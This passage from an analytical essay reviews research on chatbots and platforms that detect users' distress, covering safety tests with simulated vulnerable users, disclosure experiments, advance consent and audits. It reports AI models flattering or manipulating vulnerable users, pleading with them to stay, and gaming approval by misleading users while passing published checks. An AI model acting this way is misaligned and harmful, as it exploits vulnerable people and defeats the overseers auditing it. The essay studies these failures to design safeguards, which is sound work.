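Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. The 30 simulated users each talked to each of nine chatbots three times, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to draw out unsafe replies. Another Claude model rated each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful behaviour).

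Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. The *F* statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation between repeated runs, and a value near one suggests no real difference. *F* was 105.7 for the user's vulnerability, 26.7 for the user's aim, and 17.4 for the interaction between them. The interaction means that the same aim was riskier for some users than for others. Users with OCD got fairly safe replies unless they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Mentally healthy simulated users with the same six aims got significantly less concerning replies. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on.

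Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. That makes the judge about as reliable as one doctor, but the doctors did not agree very closely. The University of Oxford, whose researchers helped lead the study, warns that these deliberately difficult tests do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

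The study supports the objection less directly than it seems to, because users with mania and healthy users received different replies. The results mainly show that chatbots behave worse with vulnerable people, and a monitor that reads only replies could detect some of that. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In that study, an AI judge rated the safety of identical replies to questions about health and money. The replies scored 5 out of 7 when the judge had no information about the user, but 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. When users mentioned up to five facts about themselves, the chatbots' advice improved, but a gap of about one point remained. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

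A reviewer in the *Nature Medicine* study's *Peer Review File* distinguished behaviour that is harmful in any context from behaviour whose effect depends on the person. Failing to respond properly to self-harm is always wrong. Validating someone's feelings is a basic part of good therapy for psychosis, but confirming a delusion is not. Monitoring only the chatbot's replies works much better for the first kind of behaviour. Ren found a similar limit when testing 20 AI models as judges of the Replika chats. The models could detect explicit harm effectively but were limited at detecting implicit harm.

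### Crises and the case for user-level detection

A monitor that checks only the chatbot's replies may also miss a person in crisis. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Most models were too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A farewell note can look like an ordinary goodbye to colleagues unless the monitor also checks the user's earlier messages.

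*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. A missing referral is a fault in the chatbot's answer, but an auditor has to read the user's message to know that a referral was needed.

The best answer to these objections is that a chatbot can respond to a user's state without the company keeping an estimate of that state. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour across all 30 profiles, close to the best possible score. It had only the conversation, with no stored information about the users. A model from the same company judged it, but when an OpenAI model played the users and judged instead, Claude scored 1.9, still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02 in the main test.

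Changing the replies also helps modestly. When the researchers rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, the chatbot's replies over the next five turns scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. They found the replies to rewrite by reading both sides of the conversation, but the users were simulated. A company can use such tests to learn which replies endanger people with mania or OCD, and correct its chatbot, without finding out which of its customers have either condition.

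None of this can alert a relative or call an ambulance, because that requires judging how much danger a particular person is in. A company could use a separate detector for that, only for people who had signed up for something like OpenAI's Trusted Contact, and monitor only the chatbot's replies for everyone else. People in danger who had not signed up would then depend on the chatbot to recognise the danger and urge them to get help.

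## What the cases share, and which limits work

Eight of the nine cases concern systems that estimate something about a person and act on it. The exception is the Microsoft proposal, which scores a chatbot's replies. The table counts BetterHelp and Crisis Text Line as one case.

| Case | What the system detects | Who sets the objective | Intervention | Can the person see it and refuse it? | Misuse |
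|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Suicide risk; young people's moods | Facebook | Helplines and police visits; advice to advertisers | Scanning is invisible, with no opt-out | Alleged for moods; no evidence for suicide scores |
| BetterHelp and Crisis Text Line | Mental-health answers; danger in texts | The company; the charity's board | Matching, advertising; place in a queue | Few people could see the second use | BetterHelp: alleged and settled. Charity: sharing admitted, wrongness disputed |
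| Sky Betting | Response to offers; signs of harm | The company, above a legal minimum | Sending or stopping offers | Offers yes, scores no | Alleged; no finding stands |
| Companion apps | Goodbyes and distress in chat | The app's maker | Pleas to stay; gentler replies | Pleas yes, a monitor like EmoGuard no | Pleas proven in tests; targeting by mood only possible |
| Training experiment | Who will approve of harmful advice | Researchers, through ratings | Harmful advice to those users | No | Proven with simulated users |
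| ChatGPT | Distress and sensitive topics | OpenAI | Model switch, alerts, no advertisements | Alerts to a chosen contact yes; the switch only on asking | Silent switch confirmed; commercial misuse only possible |
| EU ban | Emotions in face, voice or body | Employers and schools | Mostly unlawful | Consent makes no difference | Proven once, under older law (Budapest Bank) |
| China, California, New York | Distress or suicidal talk | Legislators in part, companies otherwise | Helplines; in China also a call to a relative | China's rule has no opt-out from the call | Only possible |
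| Microsoft proposal | Risky replies by the chatbot | The operator | Changes to the chatbot | No | Only possible |

The last column contains little proof against companies. The strongest evidence comes from chatbots, because researchers can say goodbye to an app a thousand times and count the replies, which they can't do with a score that stays inside a company.

### Reused data, changed objectives and well-meant secrecy

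BetterHelp and Crisis Text Line used people's information for a second purpose that those people had little reason to expect. Purpose limitation suits this kind of misuse because moving data leaves evidence. BetterHelp had to upload email addresses to Facebook, and Loris needed a licence to use Crisis Text Line's data.

A change of objective may leave no such trace. Sky Betting could market to RTM without sending its betting records anywhere, and marketing was one of its purposes from the start. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained would be even harder to catch. Their objective, users' approval, never changed, so an investigator would find no point at which somebody replaced protection with profit. The fault was that approval is a poor measure of whether advice is good for people.

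ChatGPT's silent model switching differs from the other cases because it was hidden but apparently well meant. No single limit covers every case. A ban on selling distress data would not help the users who complained about the switching, and a button to turn off the router would not have helped BetterHelp's customers.

### Whether nudges survive disclosure

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, a platform that told people about its safeguard would weaken it, and could defend keeping it secret by arguing that secrecy saves lives.

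*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether telling people about a default weakens its effect. Volunteers gave imaginary instructions for end-of-life care on a form asking whether they would want treatments such as a feeding tube or a ventilator. Some forms had answers favouring comfort already selected, and others had answers favouring prolonging life. Among people who learned about this only afterwards, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when it was not, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among people who were warned first, the gap was 10 points. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing selected. Among those who had just learned about the default, there was still an 11-point gap between people whose first form had favoured comfort and those whose first form had not.

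The warning removed about two-fifths of the default's effect. The test was demanding because participants also learned from the warning that others had the opposite default, so they could not take the preselected answers as advice. But the choices had no consequences, and the volunteers were better educated than most Americans.

Later evidence is more favourable to disclosure. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants, and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. But two corrections for publication bias reduced that advantage to about zero, although a third increased it. The advantage also disappeared among studies that included a group with no nudge. Some disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, which is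 itself a nudge. It is safer to conclude that disclosure did not detectably weaken the nudges. Even that applies mainly to defaults, which account for 88% of the results, and only two results came from field studies.

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews much of the same research and offers a less flattering explanation. In several experiments, about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple question about what the disclosure had said. In others, people noticed the supposedly hidden nudge without being told, including 71% of one group of students. In both situations, the "disclosed" and "covert" groups knew much the same and, unsurprisingly, behaved alike. In most of the experiments with real stakes, including an earlier one by Bruns on donations, disclosure did not significantly weaken the nudge. In one where it did, the share of people giving part of a bonus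 to charity fell from 62% to 50%.

This is encouraging for protective defaults, such as a deposit limit that a gambler can lift. A platform has no good evidence that it must hide the default to make it work. The experiments used ordinary volunteers, so it is unknown whether the same holds for people in a crisis.

### Warnings about persuasion

Unlike a default, a chatbot can argue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people choose an e-book to keep while a chatbot promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*,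 asked 2,610 people to describe a real quarrel to a chatbot that always took their side. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, put pop-up warnings on political advertisements that matched the reader's personality.

| Experiment | What the warning told people | Influence without it | Influence with it |
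|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, labelled "Sponsored" | 61.2% chose a promoted book | 55.5%, not a significant fall |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | – | No reliable change in how right people felt |
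| Carrella and colleagues | The advertisement seems tailored to you | – | No meaningful change in its rated persuasiveness |

The plain AI label failed because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Describing the chatbot's goal halved its influence, and people who read that description argued back more.

The bookshop result is harder to explain, since the labels identified exactly which books the chatbot was promoting. After allowing for the one in five people who would have picked a promoted book by chance, the labels reduced the chatbot's influence by only about a seventh, if at all. Perhaps people defend political opinions they already hold but have no settled view about an unfamiliar e-book. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed people the instruction to conceal the aim, which may have made them more wary. Nobody has tested either explanation.

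Salvi and colleagues also tested a chatbot instructed to hide its intentions. This made the steering harder to notice, but 40.7% of people chose a promoted book, fewer than with the openly labelled version.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings reduced people's trust in the flattering chatbot and their interest in using it again, but did not clearly change what they believed about their quarrel. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. A company that surveyed its users after adding such a warning might see more scepticism and wrongly conclude that the warning was protecting them.

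Only one of these experiments comes close to emotional-state detection. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size, and had a chatbot argue against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. While the sensing was secret, they also rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

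After the researchers revealed the sensing, that advantage shrank to 0.33 points, but they found no clear sign that its effect on opinions had changed. The revelation always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the drop. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The sample was tiny, and the study doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. But it suggests that live signals from the body can help a persuader, which the companion-app experiments didn't test.

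### When knowing about it isn't enough

How much disclosure reduces manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, so disclosure removes most of the grounds for calling a system manipulative. On Noggle's account, disclosure helps only if it stops the person from making a mistake or giving in to pressure. A companion app could announce that its characters will plead with users to stay, and the pleas would still work by making users feel guilty about leaving. Klenk would ask whether the designers chose the plea because it gives people a reason to stay, and disclosure doesn't change why they chose it.

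Influence can therefore still work after it is disclosed, which is good in a deposit limit but bad in a sponsored chatbot. Transparency is still worth having because it lets people leave, object or tell a journalist, and it would have addressed much of the complaint about ChatGPT's router. Wei and colleagues recommend showing people when sensed data are shaping a reply, and offering a mode that removes both the data and the instructions to use them. A mode that only switched off a visible indicator would meet neither recommendation.

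Some people stop confiding when they see the notice, and so miss out on help. A general explanation beforehand and a short, neutral notice at the time are therefore probably better than a message that calls someone distressed. Disclosure also fails if the company misstates its aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that statements of purpose are only as reliable as whoever writes them, so they should be binding and open to audit.

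### Ulysses contracts

The cases differ in when and how users consent. Crisis Text Line relied on users' acceptance of its terms at sign-up when it shared conversations. RTM ticked consent boxes while he was gambling compulsively. Self-exclusion and OpenAI's Trusted Contact aim for consent given before a crisis, when the user is calmer.

Ulysses contracts, a form of advance consent, have been debated in psychiatry for decades. A person with a recurring illness agrees, while well, to treatment that they expect to refuse when the illness returns. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry* describes how such an agreement can allow hospital admission even if the patient then objects and does not meet the usual legal test of being dangerous. The article sets out ten basic requirements for a valid contract and presents these contracts as a way for patients to balance their own freedom against their welfare.

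If a patient has lost the capacity to decide, following their earlier wishes is fairly easy to defend. It is harder when the patient still has capacity and has changed their mind, a case that *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* calls "competence-insensitive". One argument for holding such a patient to the contract, from *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* (2019), is that competence comes in degrees. The patient may have been more competent when they signed than when they refused, even if they passed the test for competence both times.

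This argument would have appealed to the trial judge in RTM's case, who thought that a craving could undermine consent without removing capacity. The Court of Appeal's objective test doesn't allow for degrees of impairment. A Ulysses contract can avoid this difficulty because the person has said in advance what they want, so the company doesn't have to judge how impaired they are at the time.

The same article defends these contracts for people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before, and so know what a relapse is like and what they did last time. A gambler on his third attempt to stop has similar knowledge. A healthy 25-year-old setting up a chatbot probably doesn't, so her instructions for a crisis are partly guesswork and deserve less authority over what she says later. Researchers from Bochum, London, Berlin and Amsterdam concluded that the benefits of the psychiatric version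 clearly outweigh its risks, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages*, but that may not hold for an app.

Someone or something also has to decide that the crisis has begun. In a hospital this can be a clinician who knows the patient, but in an app it would be a classifier, perhaps with a reviewer who has never met the user. A false alarm would then mean enforcing the contract against someone who is well and has only changed her mind. That mistake is tolerable if the contract lets a friend send a worried text, but much less so if she is locked out of her account for six months.

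Letting people cancel at once protects them from such errors but removes the safeguard for those who cancel because they are getting worse. A delay of a day or two is a sensible compromise for cancelling a spending block. The same delay would be dangerous for removing an emergency contact, because a woman who has just left a violent partner needs to remove him immediately.

When fewer people enrol, more miss out on help. If 1% of ChatGPT's users named a trusted contact, and people in danger were as likely as others to do so, the system would have nobody to alert for 99% of those in danger. Asking everyone once, at a quiet moment, would raise enrolment. Asking in the middle of a crisis might drive people away. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional or social support.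 Respondents recognised an extra login check as protective but were less willing to use a chatbot that had one, because it got in the way when they felt vulnerable.

Companies could also abuse the idea. A companion app might ask its users to agree, while happy, that it should talk them out of leaving when they are upset. This has the form of a Ulysses contract, but the company collects subscription fees for as long as the user stays. Such an advance agreement is trustworthy only if it restricts what the company may gain from the user's worst moments, or sends help from someone with nothing to sell.

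### A short list of permitted actions

The decision rule given earlier picks whichever action has the highest value for the operator. A law or a company policy can limit the actions the rule may choose from. If *A* is the permitted list, the rule becomes

a* = argmax E[U(s, a) | ŝ], with a in A

Suppose *A* contains four actions after a distress signal: do nothing, show a helpline, use a more careful model, or pause advertisements. If a seller's objective replaces the protective one, the system does nothing, because the other three actions cost money and bring none in. Restricting the system to this list means it neglects distressed users instead of exploiting them, which is a real improvement for anyone the seller would have targeted.

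A system can also fail users by neglecting them. Sky Betting had a system for stopping offers, but it never stopped the offers to RTM. A list of permitted actions therefore also needs a duty to act, like the British rule that operators must stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm. Somebody outside the company has to check the threshold for flagging customers, or the company can satisfy the duty by flagging hardly anyone.

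A ban on commercial action triggered by distress could also forbid withholding an advertisement from someone in distress, because that is itself a commercial decision. A more useful rule would allow a distress signal to reduce selling but never to increase it, redirect it or change its timing. Without the restriction on timing, a betting company could hold back a bonus on the night a customer is flagged and send it the next morning. Utah's law for mental-health chatbots comes close to this rule but leaves a gap for the supplier's own upgrades.

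The ban would block some useful offers along with the worst ones. An accurate advertisement for therapy, for example, could help someone who is depressed and has never considered it. That loss seems acceptable if the platform can still show free or public services, since it earns nothing from mentioning them.

Fixed lists also make help less useful because standard messages can't be adapted to each person. A system might give a helpline number to someone who has already called it and got no answer. In the Norwegian gambling trial, a telephone call reduced losses more than a letter did, so replacing people with a few standard messages might lose much of the benefit. China's regulators had proposed prewritten replies for high-risk users and then dropped them.

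Chatbots create a more basic problem, because "reply to the user" is one item on the list but can cover almost anything. When Williams and colleagues vetoed lies about failed bookings, their chatbot learned to talk people out of booking. A company can put firm limits on alerts, payments, notifications and advertisements because it can name and count them. To limit the wording of replies, it has to rely on training and testing, including tests like Microsoft's that look only at what the chatbot said.

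### Human review before anyone else finds out

The case for review depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, *B* the benefit of acting on a right one and *H* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)H, or B/H > (1 − p)/p

In the earlier calculation about suicide alerts, the least accurate detector was right about 1% of the time. At that rate, a true alert must do roughly 100 times as much good as a false one does harm for the alerts to do more good than harm overall. Showing a helpline number may meet this standard because a false alert would do almost no harm. Sending police probably doesn't meet it. Human review in that calculation left nearly as many true cases as false ones, so a true alert would need to do only slightly more good than a false one does harm.

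The reviewers in that example also threw out a tenth of the true cases. Review takes time too, and OpenAI's one-hour target could be too long for somebody who has already taken an overdose. An emergency exception to review is reasonable, but it should be narrow, and the company should count how often it uses it. Otherwise the company will gradually start using the exception whenever the queue gets long.

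Every review also lets a stranger read a private conversation, often one in which nothing was wrong. The reviewer needs only the few messages that explain the flag. If reviewers have seconds per case, or get blamed only for the alerts they decline to send, they will approve nearly every alert, and the company will still be able to say that a human decided.

Reviewers also can't correct a bad choice of recipient, such as a hostile parent. Letting users choose the contact beforehand does more to prevent this than review does.

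### Separation and short retention

Facebook says it never used suicide predictions for advertising, which is a form of separation. At BetterHelp, by contrast, a junior marketing analyst could decide which health answers to upload. Keeping distress data from sales and engagement teams prevents such casual reuse. A product manager under pressure to raise revenue would also have to ask for access, which leaves a record and gives a colleague the chance to refuse.

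Complete separation isn't possible if the company also wants to protect people from advertisements, because the advertising system needs a signal not to show one. The company can limit that signal to an instruction with no reason or score attached, which expires when the conversation ends. The instruction would still reveal distress if that were the only possible reason for sending it, so the company should also send it for politics, ordinary illness and other sensitive subjects. OpenAI's exclusions already cover several such subjects.

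A sales team that isn't allowed to see wellbeing data can also infer it from other data. Sky Betting's marketing model didn't need a harm score to find people who responded to offers, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to use a person's favourite colour when it predicted whether they would approve of harmful advice. Separating the databases prevents copying, but two models can still learn the same thing independently, one from a person's messages and the other from their purchases at three in the morning.

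Short retention limits the damage if the wall fails, because the company can't use a deleted estimate in a later advertising product. Kwesi and colleagues found that controls for deleting conversations or accounts made people more willing to use a chatbot for emotional support than any other privacy control did, although many doubted that deletion would remove everything. Their doubt is reasonable if the company has already trained a model on the transcripts, because deleting them would not remove what the model had learned.

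Deleting records also makes a system less able to help, because one that kept nothing from one day to the next could miss a delusion like Allan Brooks's. Deletion can also protect the company by erasing the record of how often its software flagged a person, which families suing over a death will want to see. One answer is to keep records for a fixed period and give access to safety staff, courts and auditors, but not to product teams. This is less private than deletion, and whether it is worth the risk depends on how much people trust the access limits to hold.

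### Audits by user group

Averages hide harm to small groups. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, 200 of them vulnerable, and sends a promotional offer to 10% of users on an ordinary day. Then its software starts sending the offer to 15% of the vulnerable users. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.1%, which would probably go unnoticed. An auditor who looked at the 200 separately would find about 30 offers where 20 would be normal, enough to justify a closer look.

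Comparisons like this could catch a marketing model that had learned to detect distress on its own, which separation can't. They could also expose a safeguard that misses some people. An audit of Sky Betting's customers by income, for example, might have shown that poorer customers could lose everything they had without triggering a response. Auditors of emotion detectors should also compare errors across languages and cultures.

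To find out whether distressed users receive more offers, an auditor has to join the distress data to the sales data, which separation forbids. An outside body could do this on a temporary sample and publish only totals. It could also use invented accounts instead of real people, comparing vulnerable customers with matched ones as Jiang and colleagues did. Test accounts cost less and are more private, but they lack the months of history that a real system may respond to, so an audit programme probably needs both methods. Wei and colleagues suggest logging which signals the model received, when, and what instructions it had for using them. An auditor could then check the adaptation directly instead of guessing from its results.

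Outcomes are the hardest part to measure, and counts of wellness checks or referrals don't show whether people were helped. A company could ask people some weeks later whether an intervention had helped, and let them opt out of any further contact about it. The people who reply won't be typical, and the replies will leave out anyone who has died, so the auditor would also need to work with health services.

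Audits themselves take little help away from users, but a company that fears a bad result could narrow its detector or drop the safeguard, leaving some users without help. Audits also fail when the company knows the test in advance. The chatbots trained on approval passed published checks while harming users those checks left out. An auditor therefore has to choose some groups and scenarios without telling the company.

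### Whether to monitor users at all

Some people would reject all of these limits because they think the monitoring itself shouldn't exist. The EU's data-protection bodies came close to this position when they asked for a ban on inferring emotions almost everywhere. If nobody calculates a score, it can't leak or end up in a marketing tool. Promises about data are also easy to change, as BetterHelp and Crisis Text Line both showed. The Kantian objection would apply even if a company kept its promises perfectly, because the company would still be assessing people's minds without being asked.

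The opposing view is that people die when services refuse to monitor for signs of danger. Because Crisis Text Line ranks messages, someone who had taken an overdose got a quick reply, and the people who most need help may never sign up for a safeguard. On this view, it is easy to object to surveillance on behalf of people who aren't in danger.

Part of the disagreement is about how often a true alert prevents a death, which nobody knows. The detector in the suicide-alert example would produce 99 true alerts a week for each million users. If one in 50 of those prevented a death, the system would save about two lives a week, and many people would accept a good deal of monitoring for that. If the figure were one in 5,000, saving one life would take about a year of monitoring the same million people, with false alarms and guarded conversations throughout. Both figures are invented, and the published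 evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The two sides are closer on chatbots than on social networks, because a chatbot can take someone's despair into account in its reply without the company keeping a score of it. They still disagree about separate estimates of a user's state that are kept after the conversation ends or shared with someone else.

Enrolment in advance is the better default for that estimate. It respects people who object to monitoring, still serves those who want it, and leaves far fewer records for the limits on actions, access and retention to cover. Crisis lines are an exception because people who text one have asked for help and expect it to judge how urgent their message is. The default would leave out the student who has told only a chatbot and named no contact. Supporters of wider monitoring are right that some people like him might die as a result.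 Good outcome data from existing alerts could justify extending them to people who haven't enrolled. The companies running those alerts are best placed to collect it, but they have published almost none.
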